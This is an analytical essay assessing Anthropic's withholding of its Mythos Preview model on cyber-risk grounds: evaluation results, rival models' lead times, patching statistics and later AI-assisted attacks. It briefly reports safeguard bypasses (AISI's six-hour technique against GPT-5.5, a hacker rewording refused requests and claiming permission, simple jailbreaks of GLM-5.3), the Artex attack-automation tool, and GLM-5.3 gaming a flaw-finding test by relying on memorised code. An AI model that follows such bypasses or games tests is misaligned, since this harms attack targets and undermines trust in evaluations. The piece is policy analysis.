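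A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. Epoch AI identifies this version as the one Anthropic's partners had received on 7 April. With only ten attempts each, the rise from 3 to 6 on the company network could be luck, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Completing the industrial network for the first time is better evidence of improvement. The models were still making progress when they reached AISI's limit on computing, so an attacker willing to spend more might do better.

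These networks were much easier targets than those of a well-run company. The model started with network access, nobody was defending the networks, and setting off a security alert had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Anthropic's system card reports a similar limit from one outside test, in which an early version found no new way to escape a properly configured and updated sandbox.

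Many security professionals doubted that the model's skills would quickly change what criminals could do. *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), a Reuters analysis in Insurance Journal, quotes Isaac Evans, Semgrep's chief executive, who called the model "a real technical advance" but thought the wider response went beyond the evidence. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, said most threats still did not rely on AI and some ransomware attacks already took less than an hour. A researcher with early access said people had been using AI for months or years to find more bugs than they could handle, but that Mythos Preview needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, which makes it easier for less skilled people to use.

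Alex Stamos, of the cybersecurity firm Corridor, thought the danger justified the restriction. He called Project Glasswing "a big deal, and really necessary" in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, whose author disclosed being engaged to an Anthropic employee. Stamos and Evans could both be right, because a large advance in exploit building can justify giving defenders a head start even if most criminals would take a while to use it. The evidence gave Anthropic good reason to fear attacks on outdated or poorly defended systems, but much less reason to expect that anyone with the model could break into a major bank or power grid.

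### Who could check the claims

Khlaaf objected that withholding the model prevented independent experts from validating Anthropic's claims. Most critics had no access to it and had to argue from Anthropic's examples or test other models. AISI did have access, and Anthropic says that Epoch AI and METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, tested the model before its release to partners. But Anthropic chose who got access, and many of the companies that praised the model were partners in its programme.

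In an earlier and more favourable post, *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint" but argued that the public should not have to depend on the judgement of individual chief executives. Marcus called for government oversight, partly because outsiders without access can't easily tell a genuine warning from marketing.

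A developer can make its warning easier to check by stating each part as a separate prediction. For finding vulnerabilities, Anthropic could have predicted how many confirmed flaws and false alarms Mythos Preview would report on a fixed budget, compared with Opus 4.6. Outsiders could then check this by running both models on the same software. To check a prediction about attacks on networks, they would need a test with active defenders, which AISI was still developing in May.

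Independent testing does not require a public release, since a developer can give testers restricted access, as it does for partners. The testers need the model as it was on the day of the decision, so the developer should keep a copy. AISI's first tests used an early copy that performed worse than the one Anthropic's partners received on 7 April, so a reviewer who relied on those tests alone could underestimate the danger Anthropic faced.

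## How soon others had the same capability

Even if Mythos Preview was as dangerous as Anthropic feared, withholding it could protect people only until attackers had something comparable. That took between 16 days and 26 weeks, depending on how a reviewer counts.

### Calculating lead time

Lead time runs from the day the withheld model is ready to the day a comparable one is available without restriction, and reviewers can disagree about both dates. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, but Anthropic would have needed time to test it before any release. The announcement on 7 April is usually the better starting point, because Anthropic's partners received the model that day and the public might have got it around then if Anthropic hadn't withheld it. Counting from February is a better measure of Anthropic's technical lead over its rivals.

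The end date depends on what counts as "without restriction". An attacker who can get past a closed model's safeguards has the capability as soon as the model is on sale, but others must wait for a model with open weights. The end date also depends on what counts as comparable, since a rival model may match the withheld model at one skill but not another.

These are the main candidates, including Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI:

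| Model | Available | Days from 24 February | Days from 7 April | Compared with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with safeguards | 23 April | 58 | 16 | Similar at attacking a simulated network, weaker at building exploits |
| GLM-5.2, open weights | 16 June | 112 | 70 | Much weaker |
| Kimi K3, open weights | 27 July (planned) | 153 | 111 | Weaker, though it finished the simulated network once |
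| GLM-5.3, open weights | 28 August | 185 | 143 | Similar at building exploits in Anthropic's test |

### GPT-5.5

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April, and the next day Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users were getting the model. The UK's AISI soon found it about as good as Mythos Preview. According to Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, GPT-5.5 finished the institute's 32-step network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, and succeeded on 71.4% of expert-level tasks, against 68.6%. Schneier pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that anyone could get the OpenAI model.

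The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a more mixed result when it tested both models with their outer safeguards switched off. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 70.5 and Mythos Preview 65.6 on a set of 285 hacking challenges. That difference could easily be luck, because each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, a difference far too large to be luck given standard errors of about 1 point.

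The ExploitBench result matters more here because exploit building was the skill Anthropic worried about most. AISI's near tie is also less informative than it looks, because the score of 3 out of 10 came from the early copy of Mythos Preview, which did worse than the version Anthropic's partners received.

Safeguards also complicate the comparison. The Decoder reported that AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a technique that got GPT-5.5 to comply with every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

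Even a successful attacker takes a risk by using a closed model. Saxe points out in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the developer keeps logs, which will expose the attacker's methods and targets if it later discovers him. Some attackers accept that risk. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who used two older closed models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to break into at least 14 companies. The models flagged ten violations of their usage policies in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time the hacker reworded the request and said he had permission.

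GPT-5.5 probably ended Anthropic's lead for some attackers after 16 days, at least for attacks on weakly defended networks. It did not end the lead in exploit building, or for attackers who need to avoid detection.

### GLM-5.2 and the size of the gap

When Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described the model as rivalling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on long tasks. In CAISI's cyber tests, however, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 on ExploitBench, about half of GPT-5.5's score and well under half of Mythos Preview's. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

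AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reached much the same conclusion. For each open model, AISI looked for an earlier closed model that performed equally well, then counted the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, which put it four months behind. On the simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

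AISI calls this gap a "preparation time" for defenders. Four to seven months after 7 April is between 7 August and 7 November, and the weights of GLM-5.3 appeared in that period. The match is partly luck, since AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5's recent jump.

Anthropic also could not have used that estimate in April, because the comparison included a model from June. Based on the 2025 figures, an equivalent open model would have been expected between October 2026 and February 2027. A reviewer applying the expected-value test should therefore ask what lead Anthropic expected and why, since a reasonable forecast in April could have overestimated the lead by several months.

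The length of the lead over open weights depends on which test is used to judge equivalence. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It finished the simulated network in one of ten attempts, which no model before Mythos Preview had done. But it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and it never managed to run its own code in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. The lead lasted 111 days if finishing the network once is enough for equivalence and Moonshot AI published the weights on schedule, but Kimi K3 did not end it if a rival must be able to build complete exploits.

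### GLM-5.3

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was a much closer match. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai built it from the same base model as GLM-5.2 but trained it for longer on more varied tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3, which launched 59 days later. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop exploits had more than doubled, 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

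Most news reports compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, which was clearly better at building exploits. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 exploit-building tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247 in the same times. A reviewer needs to know whether Z.ai had caught up with the model that Anthropic withheld in April. These results show only that Anthropic still had a better model in August.

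Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 for GLM-5.3, close to the 57.2 that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. The two testers may have used different settings, and Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 was 3 points higher than CAISI's. If the same difference applies here, GLM-5.3 would score about 51 in CAISI's test, slightly below Mythos Preview but far above any earlier open model.

Anthropic compared the two models directly. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 is also strong at building complete exploits without human help. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), against 56 (13.7%) for Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, chance could easily explain the difference, and the data are consistent with a true difference anywhere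 from about 6 percentage points in Mythos Preview's favour to 3 in GLM-5.3's.

Anthropic has an interest in this finding because it sells access to closed models and presented the arrival of GLM-5.3 as proof that its partners had needed a head start. Fasano and colleagues also reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but never worked against safeguarded Claude models, a comparison that favours Anthropic's products. But the finding is also partly unflattering to Anthropic, because it means a free model had matched its own in under five months. The finding would be more convincing if an outside tester ran both models on the same tasks. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI tested GLM-5.3 in September and found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, but that ranking alone does not establish that it equals Mythos Preview.

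The security company Irregular was less emphatic. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of its 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, which was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model but still behind the leading closed ones (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular also asked the model to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had relied partly on its memory of the original code. A model can find a planted flaw by comparing the code with the version it remembers, but this would not help it find a flaw that was already in the original.

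Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memory doesn't necessarily give GLM-5.3 an unfair advantage. But memory is a reason to distrust a small lead on any test that uses public code, including GLM-5.3's lead over Mythos 5 on CyberGym.

The best estimate of Anthropic's lead is therefore 143 days, or just under five months, from the announcement to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. This estimate is based on the skill Anthropic feared most, and it ends on the date after which no developer could monitor or stop an attacker. The lead may also depend on the user's expertise. In *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, mtslive argues that Mythos's advantage over GLM-5.2 was large for an amateur but probably much smaller for a hostile state with hundreds of expert hackers. Such a state may have had most of what it needed by June.

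### When one developer releases what another withholds

OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale sixteen days after Anthropic declined to do the same with Mythos Preview. The two decisions could both have been right, because the companies faced somewhat different choices. GPT-5.5 was weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits, and OpenAI considered its safeguards ready, while Anthropic wanted to try its own on a less dangerous model first.

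OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies later became more alike. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, GPT-5.5 refuses fewer requests from vetted defenders for help with tasks such as analysing malware, but it still blocks clearly malicious requests. Anthropic did much the same from June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The disagreement in April was therefore mostly about whether safeguards were good enough yet. AISI's six-hour bypass suggests that OpenAI's were not very strong at launch, but it doesn't establish that waiting did more good than harm.

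A rival's decision to release is weak evidence that a capability is safe. Suppose five developers reach the same dangerous capability, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A release will usually happen even though, on average, four of the five developers judge the danger correctly. How people use the model after its release is much better evidence of whether the capability is safe.

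Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. According to Baptista and Chen, the safeguards included systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to make it refuse malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the weights, and users can undo it. Two more weeks of work on safeguards could therefore do little to prevent misuse after publication, though the vetted partners could use the time to repair software.

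Z.ai also said it was publishing the model because open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools without depending on a few closed providers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied three days after the launch that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Each position suits the company's business, since Z.ai gains from wide use of its models and OpenAI gains from customers who pay for closed ones.

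No open model had come close to GLM-5.3 at building exploits. In Z.ai's tests, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 on ExploitBench, 22 points lower than GLM-5.3. By publishing GLM-5.3's weights, Z.ai ended a lead that might otherwise have lasted longer. Lead time therefore depends on other developers' decisions as well as their technical progress.

### The argument that withholding is futile

Uren wrote in June that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle". Critics who apply this idea to a decision like Anthropic's rely on four premises:

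1. Other developers will soon build an equally capable model.
2. At least one of them will make it available in a form that attackers can use.
3. A delay that ends soon prevents little harm.
4. In the meantime, withholding keeps the model from defenders who need it.

The first premise proved correct for Mythos Preview, if five months counts as soon. The second also proved correct, but only after Uren wrote. He accepted that open models could not run fully automated campaigns, and the best open model scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. His stronger point was that ordinary hacking no longer requires the best models. That limits what withholding one of them can achieve, but the best models might still make additional attacks possible.

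The third premise is the weakest, because a short delay can prevent a lot of harm if defenders use it. Suppose a model reveals flaws that defenders need 26 weeks to repair with its help. If attackers get the model on the same day as defenders, the damage starts at $60 million a month and falls steadily to zero, for a total of about $180 million. A 16-day head start for defenders cuts the total to about $150 million, and a 143-day head start cuts it to about $8 million. But if nobody repairs anything during the delay, attackers still do the full $180 million of damage, only later.

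Real repairs are slower and less complete than in this example, since many users don't install updates and new software brings new flaws. But the example still shows why a short lead time alone doesn't prove that withholding a model was futile. Anyone arguing that it was futile must also show that the time was too short for useful repairs, or that defenders wasted it.

Saxe makes the best case for the fourth premise. In June, when the government's suspension had shut down Mythos 5, he complained that defenders had lost a closely monitored model just as attackers gained an unmonitored one. He also argued that the companies building security products need the best models, because most organisations will get the benefits of AI through those products. Restricted access solves this problem only for the organisations the developer admits. Anthropic had reached about 200 through Project Glasswing,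 a small fraction of the companies that need to defend themselves.

Uren concludes that governments should spend less effort on guardrails and export bans, and more on preparing for a time when everyone can run such a model at home. This is a good argument against relying on withholding permanently, but a much weaker one against a temporary delay, which gives governments time to prepare.

Others drew the opposite lesson from a short lead and argued that open-weight models had become too dangerous to permit. In April, Lambert objected in *Interconnects* that this reaction to Mythos Preview conflated too many unknowns. Whether or not open weights should be restricted, each developer can argue that its own restraint is pointless because another will publish, and this becomes true if they all reason that way. The argument would be much weaker if developers could reliably agree to wait for one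 another.

### Whether announcements speed up rivals

A developer that announces a dangerous capability also tells its rivals that the capability is possible and that customers and governments care about it. Some people replicated GPT-2 partly because OpenAI made it sound dangerous. If the same happened with Mythos Preview, the announcement shortened the lead Anthropic was trying to use.

The 7 April announcement cannot have led OpenAI to develop GPT-5.5, because the model's training must have been well advanced by then. OpenAI released it 16 days later, after nearly 200 early-access partners had given feedback on it. AISI took GPT-5.5's results as a sign that recent gains in cyber skill were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

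The evidence from China is more suggestive. In June, the security company 360 said that its vulnerability-finding system had reached the level of Mythos. Two months later, Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the kind of restricted access placed on Mythos, and described its own programme in language similar to Project Glasswing's. Both companies clearly used Mythos as a standard in their marketing, but that doesn't mean they would have built their systems more slowly if Anthropic had kept quiet about it.

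According to Axios, Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to get better at finding vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The model's ability to exploit them then grew faster than Z.ai had expected. Over the same two months, its ExploitBench score more than doubled, while its score on a general index of useful tasks rose by only 7 points, to 60. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the difference is consistent with Z.ai having made security a priority. Z.ai's internal plans from before and after 7 April would show whether the announcement was the reason.

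If Anthropic had kept quiet about the model, it would have had to give it to dozens of organisations without word getting out, and everyone else would have had no warning to prepare. According to AISI, the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 prompted international warnings to act on cyber risks. A developer could announce the danger but leave out details that would help a rival, such as test scores to beat or examples of the model's best work. Leaving them out might lengthen the developer's lead, but it would also make the warning less credible, because outsiders use the same details to check whether the danger is real.

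## What the delay was used for and what attacks followed

Anthropic's lead over open-weight models lasted about 143 days, during which it tried to help defenders repair software through Project Glasswing. AI-assisted attacks then rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. This rise is a poor test of the delay, because most of what the authorities have described involves other models and familiar weaknesses.

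### From a flaw to a protected user

Project Glasswing has two parts. Anthropic's partners use the model to search their own software. Anthropic itself searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. In either part, a flaw has to go through five steps before users are safer:

1. **Finding:** the model flags a possible flaw.
2. **Checking:** someone reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
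3. **Disclosure:** the finder privately tells whoever maintains the software. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch comes out.
4. **Fix:** the maintainer writes and releases a patch.
5. **Installation:** users update their copies.

A delay protects only the users who install the patch for a flaw before attackers have an equivalent model. The rest may be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw, because the published patch shows attackers where to look.

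Most of the work now comes after flaws are found. Anthropic wrote in May that progress depended on how quickly people could check, disclose and patch flaws, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by October the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Anthropic then launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and check the results themselves. This speeds up disclosure but leaves the checking to maintainers, who were already short of time.

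The installation of patches is the hardest step to observe. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. But Anthropic cautions that its count of patches doesn't mean many users have installed them, and no other published figure about the project measures installation.

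### What the published figures count

The numbers quoted about Project Glasswing range from 217 to 37,966, mostly because people count different steps. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of totals for open-source software and a ledger of each finding it has reported or plans to report. The security company VulnCheck analyses both and keeps its own list of CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) credited to Anthropic. Its latest analysis is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

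| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | 22 May | Flaws of high or critical severity that partners found in their own software |
| 37,966 | 2 November | Possible flaws in open-source software that any Claude model flagged in the past year, before anyone checked them |
| 7,349 | 2 November | Entries in Anthropic's ledger, including duplicates and withdrawn findings |
| 5,087 | 2 November | Open-source flaws that Anthropic or its contractors reported to maintainers |
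| 629 | 2 November | Reported open-source flaws that Anthropic knows maintainers have patched |
| 217 | 2 November | Ledger entries marked as fixed, by VulnCheck's count |
| 442 | 9 November | CVEs that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic |

The ledger covers flaws that Anthropic handled in open-source projects and largely omits partners' repairs to their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than the 217 fixes in the entire ledger. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. The ledger's 217 fixes therefore can't be taken as the total for Project Glasswing. But Anthropic's May update doesn't include the number of fixes partners had made for the 10,000 flaws they found, so the figure that the project's supporters quote is a count of flaws found.

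The ledger's count of 217 fixes is also too low for open-source software, since the dashboard lists 629 patches. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), from VulnCheck, had noted the same gap in September, when the dashboard listed 421 patches and the ledger 202. About 412 patched flaws are probably still labelled "disclosed" in the ledger. In Garrity's breakdown for November, 4,866 entries had that status and 217 were marked as fixed. Together they make 5,083, almost exactly the 5,087 flaws that maintainers had been told about, according to the dashboard. VulnCheck emphasises that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes in the ledger between September and November, but the dashboard's total rose by 208 in the same period.

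The ledger lags behind patches partly by design, because Anthropic names the affected project only when the disclosure period ends. A flaw that a maintainer patched on 1 October might not appear by name until mid-November. Until then, the entry shows little more than a hash, a string of characters computed from the flaw's details that hides them but lets anyone check later that Anthropic hasn't changed them. Anthropic also updates the ledger in batches, and Garrity found no update between 22 May and about the end of August. VulnCheck describes 7,349 findings as "made public" because they are listed, but outsiders still can't read most of them.

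This secrecy frustrates critics. Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The hashes are a partial answer because they will eventually let outsiders verify Anthropic's claims, though not while the debate is going on.

VulnCheck's argument about duplicates is weaker. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck instead took the rise in duplicates, from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Other evidence supports that point better. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck describes a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL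 that AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. The duplicates also did some harm, since Anthropic had already sent many of them to maintainers, who presumably spent time on the same bug twice.

The quality of the findings is also disputed. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real, but that rate includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers won't fix. Reports that nobody has reviewed may be much worse. The maintainer of the data-transfer program curl had gone through 34 reports by early November. According to VulnCheck, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low severity and nine were awaiting a decision.

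Claude also tends to overrate severity. Among the flaws with both ratings available in September, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. In May, reviewers had confirmed the rating for 62.4% of the open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical. If partners relied on the model's ratings and these were correct as often, about 6,200 of their 10,000 flaws were that serious.

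Both sides have a commercial interest. VulnCheck sells information about which vulnerabilities attackers are using, so it benefits when customers care more about exploited vulnerabilities than about the number found. Anthropic sells the models that find vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's list of CVEs is at least easy to check, because Garrity publishes it.

### How much defenders had repaired in time

The November totals come too late to judge the delay, because Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. The closest count is from early September, when Anthropic knew of 421 patches in open-source software.

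Patching has been slow. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws on 22 May. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have had no known patch after more than five months. The true share may be lower, because the May total probably included duplicates and some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. In May, Anthropic reasonably explained the low number of patches by saying that maintainers had only just received the reports, but it can no longer do so.

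Anthropic had also expected more time. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which it published on 2 June, predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or December at the earliest. GLM-5.3's weights appeared 87 days after that prediction. Although the prediction was about many companies, attackers need only one to release such a model. The 150 organisations that joined in June therefore had less than three months to use Anthropic's model before attackers could download something similar, and a reviewer should ask whether Anthropic could have admitted them sooner.

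Some of the repair work didn't require the withheld model. Within three weeks of launching a security product based on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported that customers had used the model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, five times as many as its open-source effort had patched by September. Anthropic says this is because these customers were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. The flaws may also have been easier to find.

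Restricted access to Mythos Preview should be credited only with repairs that defenders couldn't have made as quickly with older models. The best evidence for such repairs comes from Mozilla, which found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the model may not account for the whole increase. The delay probably helped people who use the partners' products more than people who depend on volunteer-run software, where most of the known flaws were still unpatched when the delay ended.

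### Two exploited vulnerabilities out of 442

VulnCheck found evidence of attacks using only two of the 442 CVEs, or 0.45%. Garrity presents this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, since attackers apparently had little use for the flaws. A supporter of Project Glasswing could reply that maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers could use them. As with the year 2000 repairs, the figure fits both explanations. It would also fit a third, that attackers are using more of the flaws and nobody has noticed yet.

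To interpret the figure, a reviewer needs to know how often attackers exploit flaws that people found in other ways, in the same kind of software, with the same severity and the same length of time since publication. If the usual rate is 1%, we'd expect between four and five exploited flaws among 442, and there would be an 18% chance of seeing two or fewer by luck. If the usual rate is 2%, that chance falls below 1%, and the low figure would need an explanation other than luck.

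Even if the rate were unusually low, a reviewer couldn't explain why without knowing when users installed the patches and whether attackers struck before or after each patch came out. One of the two exploited flaws, in the website-publishing program Ghost, lets an outsider read a site's database without logging in. If attackers used it only after the patch came out, the chain failed at the last step because the attacked sites hadn't installed the patch, and finding the flaw may have helped the attackers.

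The 442 CVEs also leave out the flaws that matter most to the decision to withhold the model, which are those attackers would have found with Mythos Preview in April. Some of these flaws were in partners' products, and the partners have since repaired them under their own names.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Many of the reported attacks involved Artex, an open-source program that connects to a language model and directs it through an intrusion, from exploring the target to copying its data. Its developer released it in July, saying it was for authorised security testing, and withdrew it on 8 October after criminals had used it. By then other people had copies. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that a search of internet records found 8,427 exposed Artex control panels up to late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of the panels belong to researchers.

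The FBI has given the most detail about which models attackers used. In an alert of 13 November, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), it said that attackers had used Artex since at least August. Artex can work with Claude, GPT, GLM and other models, but Chinese models were the most common on attacker-controlled systems, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributed this to their low price, adequate ability and lack of visible guardrails when users described an attack as a security test. It said that some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and that people with little expertise could now attack several complex targets at once.

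Attackers have used closed models too. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that Amazon found groups stealing credentials for AI services and using them to pay for further theft. A closed model's safeguards might still refuse these groups' requests, but the developer would see the requests coming from a legitimate customer's account.

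On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It blamed tools like Artex, combined with either cheap open models or access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, doesn't name specific models. The NCSC said the attacks had become faster, cheaper, more thorough and more persistent, but the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and had no tools that a typical attacker couldn't already get. It said good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

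Three weeks earlier, the agency had described a surge in flaws being found and fixed, including more than a thousand patched in the Linux kernel in one month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements are compatible if most of the autumn's attackers got in through exposed keys and badly configured systems rather than newly discovered flaws.

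On 1 December, the NCSC announced "a significant step up in cyber capability". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), it was referring to two models that had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. That result is a reason to worry about 2027, but it gives a reviewer almost no evidence about the autumn attacks or the April decision.

On 5 December, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement worldwide since at least October. It described Artex as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks, which typically chain together several minor configuration mistakes to gain control of a system. The FBI did not attribute the campaigns to a particular model or give the number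 of incidents. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

Japan has better data on breaches. Companies reported 830 breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with 303 in all of September, or about 10 a day, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). But reports had already almost doubled before anyone could download GLM-5.3, from 105 a month in the previous fiscal year to an average of about 192 a month from April to August.

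The figures don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, although Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools. They record when a company reported a breach, not when it happened, and a single attack on a shared supplier could lead to many reports. They also exclude financial firms, so they miss the attacks on Japanese financial institutions that Greig links to Artex. The government's spokesman stressed a change in scale, the rapidly growing number of large leaks. No public figures show which models the attackers used.

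**The PHP flaws.** The October emergency over PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, was different because security researchers found the flaws. PHP's maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October. OpenAI said that advanced AI had found the problem before attackers did, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports more precisely that the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to identify one of the two. *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (Tom's Hardware) describes researchers turning a two-year-old bug into working exploits in two weeks.

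Many websites went offline that day, but *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that their operators had shut them down as a precaution, which doesn't establish that anyone had hacked them. The episode therefore shouldn't count as an attack. It supports Anthropic's claim that AI would uncover dangerous flaws in software that almost everyone relies on. It also shows that at least one such flaw remained more than six months after Project Glasswing began, and that a rival's model could help find it.

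### Whether the rise vindicates the delay

Anthropic warned that cyberattacks would become cheaper and easier once comparable models spread without safeguards. Such a model appeared at the end of August, and the NCSC dates the marked rise in attacks from September. Supporters of the delay can argue that without it, the same rise would have begun in April, when defenders were less prepared.

The rest of the evidence fits less well than the timing. Attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models over the more capable GLM-5.3. They were also abusing Artex by August, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public for a few days at most. And they mostly took advantage of ordinary security mistakes, whereas Anthropic had mostly feared complex exploits. Better attack software and cheap, moderately capable models explain most of what the authorities describe, and withholding Mythos Preview could not have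 delayed either by much.

The autumn's attacks would probably have been much the same even if Project Glasswing's partners had repaired every flaw they found, because a patch for Firefox doesn't protect a company that has left a password on a public server. Critics could argue that the delay was wasted, since the attacks came anyway and most of the open-source flaws remained unpatched, but the attacks are weak evidence for that.

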